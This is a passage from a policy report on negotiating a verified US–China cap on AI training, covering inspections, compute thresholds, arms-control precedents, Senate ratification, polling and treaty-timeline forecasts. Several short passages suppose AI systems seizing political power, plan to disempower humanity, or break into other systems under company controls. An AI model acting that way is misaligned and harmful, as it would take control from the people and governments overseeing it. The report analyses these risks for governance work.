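| Declarations | Each makes its companies report large data centres and planned training runs | A regulator with power over developers and cloud companies | A common measure of computing power, and intelligence that can reveal an undeclared site |
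| Trial inspections | Each admits foreign inspectors to a few agreed sites | A joint team with rules on secrecy | Equipment that can tell training from everyday use without exposing a model's weights |
| Verified limit | Both ratify a cap and agree what happens after a violation | A permanent inspectorate and a body to settle disputes | A reliable estimate of how many chips remain unaccounted for |

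Testers would learn from incident reports which failures to look for. The test results would then help officials decide which training runs were large enough to need advance notice. Inspectors could compare the notices and declarations with what they found on site, and trial inspections would show how much a party that cheated could hide.

The sequence becomes much harder at the third step, which requires a complete list of data centres. In the first two steps, governments share information they would mostly be willing to give anyway. The list could help an enemy choose targets, and a government would need new legal powers to compel companies to supply it. The fourth step would be the first to bring foreign officials into privately owned buildings full of trade secrets.

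Before taking the final step, negotiators would have to match the cap to what inspectors could detect. If an H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, or 40 per cent of its peak, reaching MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations would take 2.5 billion chip-seconds, or about 29,000 chip-days. A thousand hidden chips could do it in a month. To rule that out in a country with a million such chips, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.9 per cent of them. Sixteen chips would take about five years, which helps to explain why MIRI would monitor clusters above that size.

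If the cap were 10²⁶ operations, a cheater would need 100,000 chips to reach it in the same month, and inspectors could tolerate a much larger error. A looser cap is easier to verify, but it allows more capable models. Better training methods weaken either cap over time.

### Whether small steps lead to larger ones

European arms control is the best precedent for moving from notification to limits. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, governments promised to announce military manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. At Stockholm in 1986, they lowered the threshold, made the notices compulsory and accepted inspections that the host could not refuse. In 1990, NATO and the Warsaw Pact agreed on equal ceilings for tanks, artillery and aircraft. By then, their officers had years of practice giving notice and some experience inspecting one another.

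However, there was little progress in the first decade, and it sped up only after Gorbachev took power. Small steps helped once a leader wanted to go further, but there is little sign that they gave him that desire.

A modest agreement can also reduce the pressure for a better one. The test ban of 1963 ended most of the fallout that had alarmed the public, and a comprehensive ban took another thirty-three years to negotiate. Leaders who have opened an AI warning line could likewise say they have dealt with the problem. Delay also creates a problem that tank negotiators did not face. MIRI warns that advances in algorithms and chips will make its agreement harder to enforce the longer governments wait, which counts against its own proposal to proceed in six stages.

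The value of an early step depends largely on whether it leaves behind something useful. A staffed office, a tested inspection method or an accurate chip register would save time even if the next agreement came ten years later, but a joint declaration may leave nothing useful. By that standard, the verification research in MIRI's first stage is worth more than the declaration that accompanies it.

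### How much detail has to come first

Some advocates want governments to agree now that nobody may build superintelligence until it is safe, and to work out the rules afterwards. Treaties often begin this way, because governments don't know what others will accept until they start to bargain. Canada invited governments to sign a landmine ban before anyone had settled the text, and the United States and the Soviet Union presented their draft non-proliferation treaty with the article on inspections still blank.

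In 1946, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the goal of eliminating nuclear weapons, but they failed to reach a treaty because they could not agree on the order of the commitments. At Vladivostok in 1974, Ford and Brezhnev agreed on equal total numbers of strategic weapons, and officials from both countries then argued for years about which weapons counted.

Negotiators could leave the exact computing threshold for regulating AI development to a technical body, as MIRI's draft does, subject to either power's veto. But they would have to settle its rough size early, because it determines whether the treaty affects only a few giant companies or also covers university laboratories, and how closely inspectors must look. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds of 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Negotiators would also need to agree on what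 to count and who may check it, or governments could sign with different understandings of what the treaty requires.

Negotiators could also build the means of enforcing a pause before deciding whether to have one. Quartz (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic called for a mechanism that would let developers and governments jointly slow or stop frontier work. According to Fortune (2026), the AI company employees who wrote to Washington that summer also asked for help building such tools, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. This sequence lets people who disagree about the danger work together. But neither government is likely to open its data centres for an option it does not expect to use.

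### Whether arms control suits AI at all

Sceptics object to all of these sequences. The Council on Foreign Relations described Anthropic's idea as "an extremely complex process of AI arms control". Dodge and Hochberg (2026) go further in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They call it a category error to treat AI as a kind of weapon that governments can count and cap. A single model can do legal work, write phishing emails and help to design proteins on the same day, and inspectors counting equipment would notice no difference. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument.

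They also expect China to cheat. In their view, American courts would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies could ignore it. They argue that Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles show that other governments may do nothing even when they know about cheating.

Arms control is possible for technologies with civilian uses. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit commercial factories that handle chemicals with peaceful uses. They can look for listed substances, but nobody can find a phishing campaign by examining a model's weights. The objection is therefore strongest against rules on how people use AI, including the ban on AI-made biological weapons that Amodei would put first. It is weaker against a cap on training, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity even if they cannot tell what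 a finished model will do.

Dodge and Hochberg would instead deny China advanced chips, the machines that make them and access to them through cloud services. That also requires governments to know where the chips are, and the paper gives examples of their failure to track them. Singapore charged three men in 2025 with allegedly misrepresenting where servers were going, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through the cloud. Such leaks do less damage to export controls than to a low cap on training, because export controls can work by slowing a rival down, while a single hidden cluster could defeat the cap.

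## Elections, leaders' terms and ratification

If a US president negotiated a treaty with China to cap AI training, the Senate would still have to approve it. The Constitution lets the president make treaties only if "two thirds of the Senators present concur". Senators vote on a resolution, often with conditions attached, and the president then decides whether to ratify the treaty. If all 100 senators attend, 34 can block it. No party has held two-thirds of the seats since the 1960s, so a treaty needs votes from both parties.

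In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a game at two tables, one abroad and one at home. A negotiator whose legislature would accept few possible agreements has a good excuse for refusing concessions, but is also more likely to fail to reach an agreement.

### Three votes in the Senate

Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, on 8 April 2010. Republican senators, led by Jon Kyl, wanted more money for the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads, and Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years. He also assured senators in writing that the treaty would not restrict his missile defence plans. Democrats had just lost seats in the midterm elections, and the next Senate would have had to restart its proceedings on the treaty, so they pressed for a vote before the new senators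 took office. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26 on 22 December 2010, with the support of thirteen Republicans but not Kyl.

President Clinton signed the comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty in September 1996, but the Senate rejected it three years later. He sent it to the Senate in 1997, where Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to hold hearings. Democrats kept demanding action, and Republican leaders, who had quietly counted enough opponents to defeat the treaty, suddenly agreed to a vote within two weeks. Opponents argued that monitors might miss small explosions and that the United States might one day need to test its ageing warheads. Clinton asked for a postponement too late. On 13 October 1999, senators voted 48 to 51 on the treaty, denying it even a simple majority.

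Senators can also set terms before there is a treaty to vote on. On 25 July 1997, four months before the climate conference in Kyoto, they voted 95–0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. It opposed signing any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would set new emissions limits for rich countries without new commitments from developing countries over the same period. The resolution was not binding, and American negotiators accepted a protocol that set no limits for China or India. The United States signed it in 1998, but President Bill Clinton never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

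A similar resolution on AI would be easy to write. Few senators would vote against a demand that any limit on American developers apply to Chinese developers at the same time, and American negotiators would presumably want that anyway. A clause about economic harm would threaten a treaty more, because opponents could invoke it against almost any cap on training. Still, a president would be better off learning the Senate's terms before the talks than after signing.

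### Agreements that avoid the two-thirds vote

Presidents can also make executive agreements. Some rest on the president's own powers, while others need simple majorities in both houses of Congress. Congress approved the SALT freeze on missile launchers by simple majorities in September 1972, and demanded that any later treaty give the United States equal numbers, which is partly why Ford sought equal totals at Vladivostok. A 1961 law requires either a treaty or an act of Congress for any agreement that limits American armaments in a "militarily significant manner". Lawyers could argue for years about whether a cap on AI training meets that test. A president could set up a warning line alone, because it clearly does not limit armaments in that way.

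The 2015 Iran deal had an even weaker legal basis because it consisted of political commitments. That March, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke such a deal "with the stroke of a pen". Congress gave itself the right to review and reject the deal. In September, 58 senators voted to move towards rejection, two fewer than they needed to end debate. The deal therefore survived with the support of only 42 senators, whereas a treaty would have needed as many as 67. On 8 May 2018, President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the deal, without a vote in Congress. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the following year.

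Chinese negotiators know this history. If asked to open data centres in return for an American promise that might last only until the next election, they would be sensible to offer only what they could withdraw as quickly.

Senate approval protects a treaty less than the difficulty of getting it suggests. Senators approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by 88 votes to 2 in 1972, but in December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal without asking the Senate. A domestic law is usually harder to undo, because Congress has to repeal it. A cap on AI training would probably need such a law anyway, since an executive agreement alone does not give a president the power to stop a private company's training run.

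### How China approves a treaty

China's cabinet, the State Council, oversees the negotiation of treaties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for the legislature between its annual sessions, votes on whether to ratify the most important ones, including any that conflict with Chinese law. Many lesser agreements need only the cabinet's approval. The Communist Party's leaders decide beforehand, so the result of a vote is rarely in doubt. The Standing Committee approved the agreement founding WAICO, China's AI organisation, less than four months after the signing ceremony.

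China can also be slow to ratify treaties. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on the same day as the United States and has never ratified it. Chinese leaders can leave a treaty unratified for decades without a public defeat, and foreigners struggle to find out whether the army, a ministry or the top leader objects. Opposition in the United States is easier to observe because diplomats can count how many senators support a treaty.

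### The calendar to January 2029

| Date | How it could hurry a deal | How it could stall one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January 2027: a new US Congress | Committees can hold hearings on what an agreement should contain, and members have two years to pass any law it needs. | Unfinished bills lapse, and sponsors must start again. Neither party will have close to 67 senators. |
| Autumn 2027: China's party congress is due | Xi may want a diplomatic success to show the party. Officials appointed afterwards can expect several years in their posts. | Officials hoping for promotion avoid anything that looks like weakness towards Washington, and experienced negotiators may change jobs. |
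| 7 November 2028: US presidential election | Trump cannot run again and may want an agreement as part of his legacy. | Candidates may promise to cancel it, and China may prefer to wait for the winner. |
| 20 January 2029: a new US president | A president who supports a deal has four years to complete and defend it. | A president who opposes it can drop an executive agreement at once. Even a supporter may order a long review. |

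In *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support*, an article for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Salvador (2026) argues that strong AI agreements with China would earn Trump a Nobel Peace Prize. A Republican president has an advantage with the Senate because his own party finds it harder to accuse him of being soft on a rival. The Senate approved Reagan's INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5 on 27 May 1988, less than six months before a presidential election. A Democrat probably could not have won so many Republican votes for the same text.

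The change of president that followed, by contrast, delayed the treaty limiting strategic weapons, which Reagan had left unfinished. Although George H. W. Bush had been Reagan's vice-president, he spent months reviewing policy before he resumed the talks, and he signed the treaty only in July 1991.

If Trump wanted the Senate to vote before the 2028 election, he would probably need a signed text by early that year, soon after the Chinese party congress. The Senate would have one more chance to vote between the election and 3 January 2029, as it did under Obama after the 2010 midterms. Negotiators could agree on a warning line or a political statement at almost any point in this calendar.

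### What voters fear and what they would give up

Americans are worried about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago's NORC. The survey ran from 24 to 28 September, beginning on the day Trump received Xi at the White House. Asked whether AI development in the United States was "too fast", "about right" or "too slow", 64 per cent chose "too fast", including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten called it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

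These answers show concern, but respondents were not asked to give anything up. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, comes closer to measuring whether people would. It found that 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and that 86 per cent would require developers to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development". On a separate question with four options, 30 per cent wanted companies to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. However, a slowdown sounds like a sacrifice by the companies, whose leaders 74 per cent of people trust little or not at all.

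Support for slowing AI development weakens when it could mean falling behind another country. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The same people were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the risk. A treaty's opponents would warn senators about falling behind. Their argument applies best to a slowdown by the United States alone, since a treaty that China kept would reduce that danger. Voters' support might depend more on whether they believed China would keep the treaty than on how much they feared AI.

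The most favourable result on a deal with China comes from a question that is much easier to support. Salvador cites a poll, without naming the pollster, in which 77 per cent supported and 9 per cent opposed Trump forging a deal "making sure terrorists can't use AI to launch cyberattacks or build biological weapons". The part of the question he quotes does not mention inspectors in American data centres or limits on American companies, and naming Trump probably affected Republicans and Democrats differently. Still, the result suggests that an agreement against misuse would be popular. Quinnipiac also found more people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52 per cent) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33 per cent).

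Few voters are likely to choose a senator because of an AI treaty. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June, 27 per cent thought human extinction because of AI was likely, but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Nearly all of those who expected extinction ranked other issues higher, so a senator who rejected a treaty might lose few votes at the next election. The break-ins at other organisations' systems became public after the poll and may have changed how voters rank AI.

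The parties' supporters have also moved apart, which matters for a vote that needs both parties. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern has risen from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals since 2023 but barely changed among conservatives, from 45 to 44 per cent. In September 2026, 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

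Democrats and Republicans differ less over remedies. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative it offered, and the margins held across the parties. The institute campaigns for such standards, but AP-NORC also found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave priority to human control. Presenting a treaty as a way to keep people in charge of AI might therefore attract Republicans who do not expect a catastrophe.

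### The White House accord and the Sanders–Casar bill

On 29 September 2026, five days after his meeting with Xi in Washington, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It uses Trump's term for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

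- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it acts as intended, and keep it from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent directors that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it "morally binding". It also allows that laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

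Six days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would make rules compulsory and much stricter. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban would cover any system that can match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first test is so broad that it might apply to some existing models. The bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies that broke the law could lose the right to exist, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

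The bill would also make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban and have the new department work with the State Department on international agreements. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, whose term ends in January. Common Dreams reported that more than two-thirds of voters in a Data for Progress poll agreed with the proposal, but poll questions about a bill's aims usually leave out the arguments opponents would make in a campaign.

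Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who praised the sponsors but wanted a "more measured approach" at home. Three weeks earlier he had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi. His position is consistent if the main danger of slowing down is that China won't, but it delays American rules until China agrees.

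There is a good precedent for acting at home first. The United States banned most spray cans containing CFCs in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol. American manufacturers then had less to lose from a treaty and some reason to want foreign competitors under similar rules. A compulsory AI law would also help negotiators, because a regulator that could already demand records from American data centres could supply the declarations a treaty needed. The accord would help much less with this, because Chinese officials would have little reason to trust an auditor that an American company had chosen.

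The accord could make an agreement less likely if Congress and the public accept Sacks's view that the companies have dealt with the problem. Both a compulsory pause and the companies' voluntary slowdowns could weaken China's reason to bargain.

Congress could reduce both problems by passing limits that took effect only when China adopted equivalent ones that American officials could verify. Such a law would meet the main demand of the Byrd–Hagel resolution. It would also hold some executives to their word. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites statements from early 2026 in which Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, favoured slowing or pausing development if other countries did too. China might dismiss a conditional law as pressure, but its negotiators would at least know that Congress had already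 approved the American limits.

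## Estimating how long a treaty would take

The time a treaty takes matters because AI may become too capable for the treaty to help before it is in force. A planner can estimate the finishing date by adding up five stages:

- *awareness*, until leaders are worried enough to accept a limit
- *mandate*, until they order officials to write one
- *negotiation*, until signature
- *approval*, until entry into force
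- *working verification*, until each side can check the other

In symbols:

T = t₀ + A + M + N + R + V

Here t₀ is the starting date, A, M, N, R and V are the lengths of the five stages in that order, and T is the date the treaty starts working. If D is the last date the treaty would still be useful, it arrives in time when T < D. Nobody knows any of these quantities, so a forecaster can only estimate the probability that T comes before D.

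### Guest's model

Oliver Guest, then a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, published a model of this kind in 2023. It concerns an agreement between the United States and China that would prohibit training runs likely to produce powerful AI with harmful goals. Inspectors and devices in the chips would check compliance. The model begins with a *risk awareness moment*, the point after which concern about extreme AI risk is so high that drastic measures "become possible, though not inevitable". Guest thought it 90 per cent likely that the agreement would need such a moment among policymakers in at least one of the two countries, and 60 per cent likely that it would also need one among the public.

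Guest estimated that if both countries reach that point and at least ten people in the AI safety field work mainly on getting the agreement, there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States and its allies would agree on what they wanted. If they did, he gave a 70 per cent chance that serious talks with China would follow, meaning talks that would eventually succeed unless a catastrophe came first. The combined chance is about 40 per cent.

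In those cases he expected about four years from the risk awareness moment to signature, with a 90 per cent range of two to eight years. He started from the average lengths of five kinds of past negotiation, weighted by how relevant he thought each kind was.

| Kind of agreement | Weight | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 years |
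| First agreements on major categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 years |
| Nuclear inspection agreements with richer states | 20% | 9.4 years |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 years |
| The subset of these that concerned security and that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 years |

For the last two rows, Guest used data that Nicole Simonelli collected on 168 agreements for *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (2011). The weighted average is 4.5 years. Guest shortened it a little because he expected frightened leaders to hurry and because AI might help negotiators find compromises. He also made small adjustments in the other direction because AI is difficult to verify and new agreements have been scarce since the Cold War.

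The inspection agreements greatly affect the result. Without them, the average of the other four rows is 3.3 years. They are not very comparable with the other rows because Guest timed them from the day a state joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty until its inspection agreement took effect, which includes years when a government may have been in no hurry. But they are the only row devoted to setting up inspections, which an AI treaty would need, so leaving them out would probably make the estimate too optimistic.

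Guest gave a 70 per cent chance that, within six months of signature, the agreement would be either fully in force or "informally mostly followed". Informal compliance is easier to achieve than legal entry into force and would not require a Senate vote. He did not estimate how likely all this was to happen in time.

### The Bristol forecast

A follow-up from the Bristol AI Safety Centre tried to answer that question for policymakers only later the same year. It estimated a 44 per cent chance that policymakers in the United States were already having a risk awareness moment. For China, its summary gives 54 per cent and its main text 57 per cent, a small difference given the main text's range of 45 to 68 per cent. If the moment had not yet come, the follow-up put the chance of one by 2026 at 60 per cent.

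The author guessed that negotiations would take one or two years, but the forecast uses Guest's estimate of four because Guest had done more research. It presents his 70 per cent figure as the chance of a treaty having legal force, leaving out the looser half of his definition. It then allows six to twelve months for oversight to work in practice, or as little as one to three months if companies and governments prepare beforehand.

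For D, Guest had used the point of no return, when people lose the ability to reduce the danger meaningfully. The Bristol author thought it more useful to ask when this agreement would stop being worth pursuing, which could be earlier. This could happen if AI became so efficient that controlling chips was no longer a way to control it (a 20 to 40 per cent chance). It could also happen if AI systems took over political power, probably within a year of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that could raise world economic growth above 20 per cent a year. Or the economy might come to depend on AI too heavily for governments to restrict it. The author gave this last outcome a 60 to 80 per cent chance and expected it about two years before transformative AI. Published estimates at the time had a median of 2045 for transformative AI, and the author concluded that there was at least a 40 per cent chance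 that there would be enough time.

This was the author's overall judgement, not a calculation from the earlier figures. It is also only the chance of having enough time for a treaty. If Guest was right that governments would negotiate seriously in 40 per cent of cases, and the two probabilities are independent, the chance of a treaty in time is about 16 per cent.

As of late 2026, the awareness forecasts look too high, though the definition makes them hard to score. The Bristol author expected events like the 2026 break-ins and company leaders' calls for a slower pace to cause alarm, yet President Trump still opposed limits. The United States has not had a risk awareness moment if that requires a government that would consider drastic limits, but it may have had one if a bill in Congress to ban superintelligence is enough to show that drastic measures are "possible". It is harder to judge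 from outside whether China has had one.

Guest's four-year estimate has not been fairly tested, because the four years begin only once awareness does. If awareness began in 2023, as the Bristol author thought quite possible, a treaty would be due for signature in 2027, but no government has yet given anyone a mandate to negotiate it. Guest also thought the easiest route would most likely be for the United States to agree terms with its allies before approaching China, and put the probability at about 50 per cent. Instead, the United States and China talked directly in 2026.

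### How long real treaties took

The table measures from the first formal talks to signature and to entry into force, in years.

| Treaty | First formal talks | To signature | To entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early notification of nuclear accidents | July 1986 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Five-Power naval treaty | November 1921 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| New START | May 2009 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
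| Landmine ban | October 1996 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | November 1969 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Comprehensive nuclear test ban | January 1994 | 2.7 | Not in force |
| INF Treaty | November 1981 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | May 1955 | 8.2 | 8.4 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | 12.8 | 17.1 |

The choice of starting date can greatly change these numbers. The National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)* dates the effort to May 1955, when a UN disarmament subcommittee took up the subject. Counting from the Moscow talks of July 1963 would give three weeks to signature instead of eight years.

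The Chemical Weapons Convention has at least three plausible starting dates. The subject went on the agenda of the disarmament conference in Geneva in August 1968, and the conference set up a working group in March 1980, according to a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists. The group was not asked to work out what a ban would contain until 1984, according to a fact sheet from the OPCW (2020), the body that now enforces the convention. The convention was signed in January 1993, so it took about 24, 13 or 9 years, depending on the starting date.

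Negotiators of the fast treaties had usually done much of the work beforehand. The drafters of the accident convention had the IAEA's guidelines, Hughes arrived in Washington with a list of ships to scrap, and the ozone negotiators had spent years on the Vienna Convention. New START is the encouraging case for AI because it included inspections and still took less than a year to negotiate. But American and Russian inspectors had been visiting each other's bases since the 1990s, so its negotiators could adapt rules both sides had used.

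The fast treaties also did not wait for reluctant states. The accident convention got the three consents it needed to enter into force on the day it opened for signature, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). The landmine ban went ahead without the great powers, but a limit on frontier AI would achieve little without them.

Agreeing on new verification seems to take the longest. Diplomats discussed biological and chemical weapons together in the 1960s, then split the talks. The biological convention, which has no inspections, was ready by 1972, while the chemical convention, which includes them, took two decades more. Verification was not the only difference, since armies valued chemical weapons more, but the comparison suggests that the top half of the table may be a poor guide to how long a verified cap on AI training would take.

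Statistical studies point to other causes of delay. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, examined 88 regional trade agreements and found that talks lasted longer when more countries took part and when the countries came from different regions. Talks between the United States and China would have the advantage of involving only two countries, but those countries are in different regions. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, found that agreements with no fixed term took twice as long to negotiate as short-term ones. A government has less reason to hold out for perfect terms if it can renegotiate in five years. Governments may also choose fixed terms for easier subjects, which would explain some of the difference. Even so, an AI treaty that expired after five years would be worth considering,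 especially because training methods change so fast.

The table's largest distortion is that it leaves out negotiations that never ended in a signature, because nobody can measure their full length. The median time to signature is just under two years. Adding four attempts that never produced a treaty to sign, and counting them as longer than any completed negotiation, raises the median to more than four years. The four are the Baruch Plan, the inspection protocol for biological weapons, the autonomous weapons talks, and a ban on producing nuclear material for bombs, which governments agreed to negotiate in 1995 and have barely begun negotiating. A different choice of failures would give a different number, and nobody has a complete list. Guest looked hard for data on how many proposed agreements governments eventually make and found none.

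### A timetable from January 2027

The example below starts in January 2027 and ends with a verified limit on AI training that binds the United States and China. The negotiation and approval times come from real treaties, but the awareness and mandate times are guesses. For verification, the fast and middling columns use the longer end of the Bristol ranges, and the slow column doubles the middling figure.

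| Stage | Fast | Middling | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 6 months | 18 months | 36 months |
| Mandate | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months |
| Negotiation | 9 months (Montreal Protocol) | 30 months (Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty) | 72 months (INF Treaty) |
| Approval | 2 months (Partial Test Ban Treaty) | 10 months (New START) | 51 months (Chemical Weapons Convention) |
| Working verification | 3 months | 12 months | 24 months |
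| Total | 21 months | 76 months | 195 months |
| End date | October 2028 | May 2033 | April 2043 |

On the fast timetable, governments would sign in spring 2028 and the Senate would vote that summer, shortly before the presidential election. On the middle timetable, the mandate would come in January 2029, as a new American president took office. On Guest's own figures, if awareness came in January 2027, governments would sign in early 2031 and the agreement would probably take effect by the middle of that year.

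Published forecasts of very advanced AI differ so much that whether any of these dates is soon enough depends on which forecast is right. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give some of the shortest timelines in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. If they are right and a treaty must be working before such AI arrives, there is a substantial chance that even the fast timetable would finish at least nine months too late.

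*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives dates at the long end of the range. In April and May, the institute asked its panel when most of them would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed, defined as affordable AI that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, had a median of 2047. The fast and medium treaty timetables finish years before these dates, and the slow one still finishes before the median.

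Recent experience favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. Experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. A planner who relied on the panel's dates would be trusting the groups that had recently underestimated progress, although their errors over 18 months do not show how wrong the panel is about 2050.

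One problem with the short forecasts is that they keep changing. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put his median for very advanced AI at 2028 in April 2025 and at around 2030 by that November, according to the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his date for the automation of coding moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. These forecasts concern different milestones, but the group's view of the deadline has shifted by a year or more several times since 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters, judged none of them especially reliable.

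None of these milestones is D. If the Bristol author is right that governments become too dependent on AI two years before it transforms the economy, the period in which a treaty would be useful ends sooner. But a treaty that came after the first superhuman researcher could still help if it stopped other developers or kept the existing ones from going further.

### Why the stages do not simply add up

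Governments can work on several stages at once, so the sum can be too long. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature on 13 January 1993, and the commission preparing its inspections first met on 8 February, as Stock, in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, records. That was four years before entry into force. If engineers start on verification now and need a time P to finish, the formula becomes:

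T = t₀ + max(A + M + N + R, P)

"Max" means the longer of the two. The middle timetable would then end in May 2032 instead of May 2033, if verification was ready by the time the treaty took effect. But engineers cannot finish everything in advance, because the equipment they need depends on where negotiators set the cap.

Adding up the typical lengths of the five stages also usually gives a date that is too early, because a stage can overrun by a decade but can't finish early by more than its typical length. Long talks also give governments time to change their minds, which is why Leicht expects shifts in how leaders see AI to disrupt the talks.

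Multiplying probabilities magnifies errors too. If Guest's estimates of 60 and 70 per cent were both 15 percentage points too high, the correct product would be 25 per cent, and if both were 15 points too low, it would be 64 per cent. The stages also influence one another. A president who doubts the danger would delay the mandate, the bargaining and the Senate vote, so very slow and very fast outcomes are both likelier than they would be if the stages were independent. If they were independent and each had a one-in-ten chance of going as slowly as in the slow column, the chance of all five doing so would be one in 100,000.

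Awareness and the deadline are also connected. Rapid progress in AI may frighten leaders sooner, but it brings D closer. Guest warns that campaigners who raise the alarm could gain nothing if they also prompt a government to start a crash programme.

Provisional measures can change behaviour long before a treaty is in force. While negotiating a test ban in the late 1950s, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing under an informal moratorium that began almost five years before the treaty. Washington and Beijing could likewise pause their largest training runs when they issued a mandate, in August 2027 on the fast timetable or January 2029 on the middling one. Such a pause would also delay D, since Lifland and colleagues assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown when estimating their dates.

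Salem Press notes that the test moratorium lasted less than three years before the Soviet Union and the United States resumed testing. An AI pause that began with the middling mandate and lasted as long would end by January 2032, four months before the treaty entered into force and sixteen months before verification was working.

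## Published scenarios and simulation exercises

Several groups have tried to work out why two rival governments would agree to an AI treaty, either by writing detailed scenarios or by having officials and analysts act out a crisis. Timeline estimates, which add up the time each stage of a treaty would take, don't explain this. Some of the groups' accounts are now old enough to compare with events.

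### AI 2027

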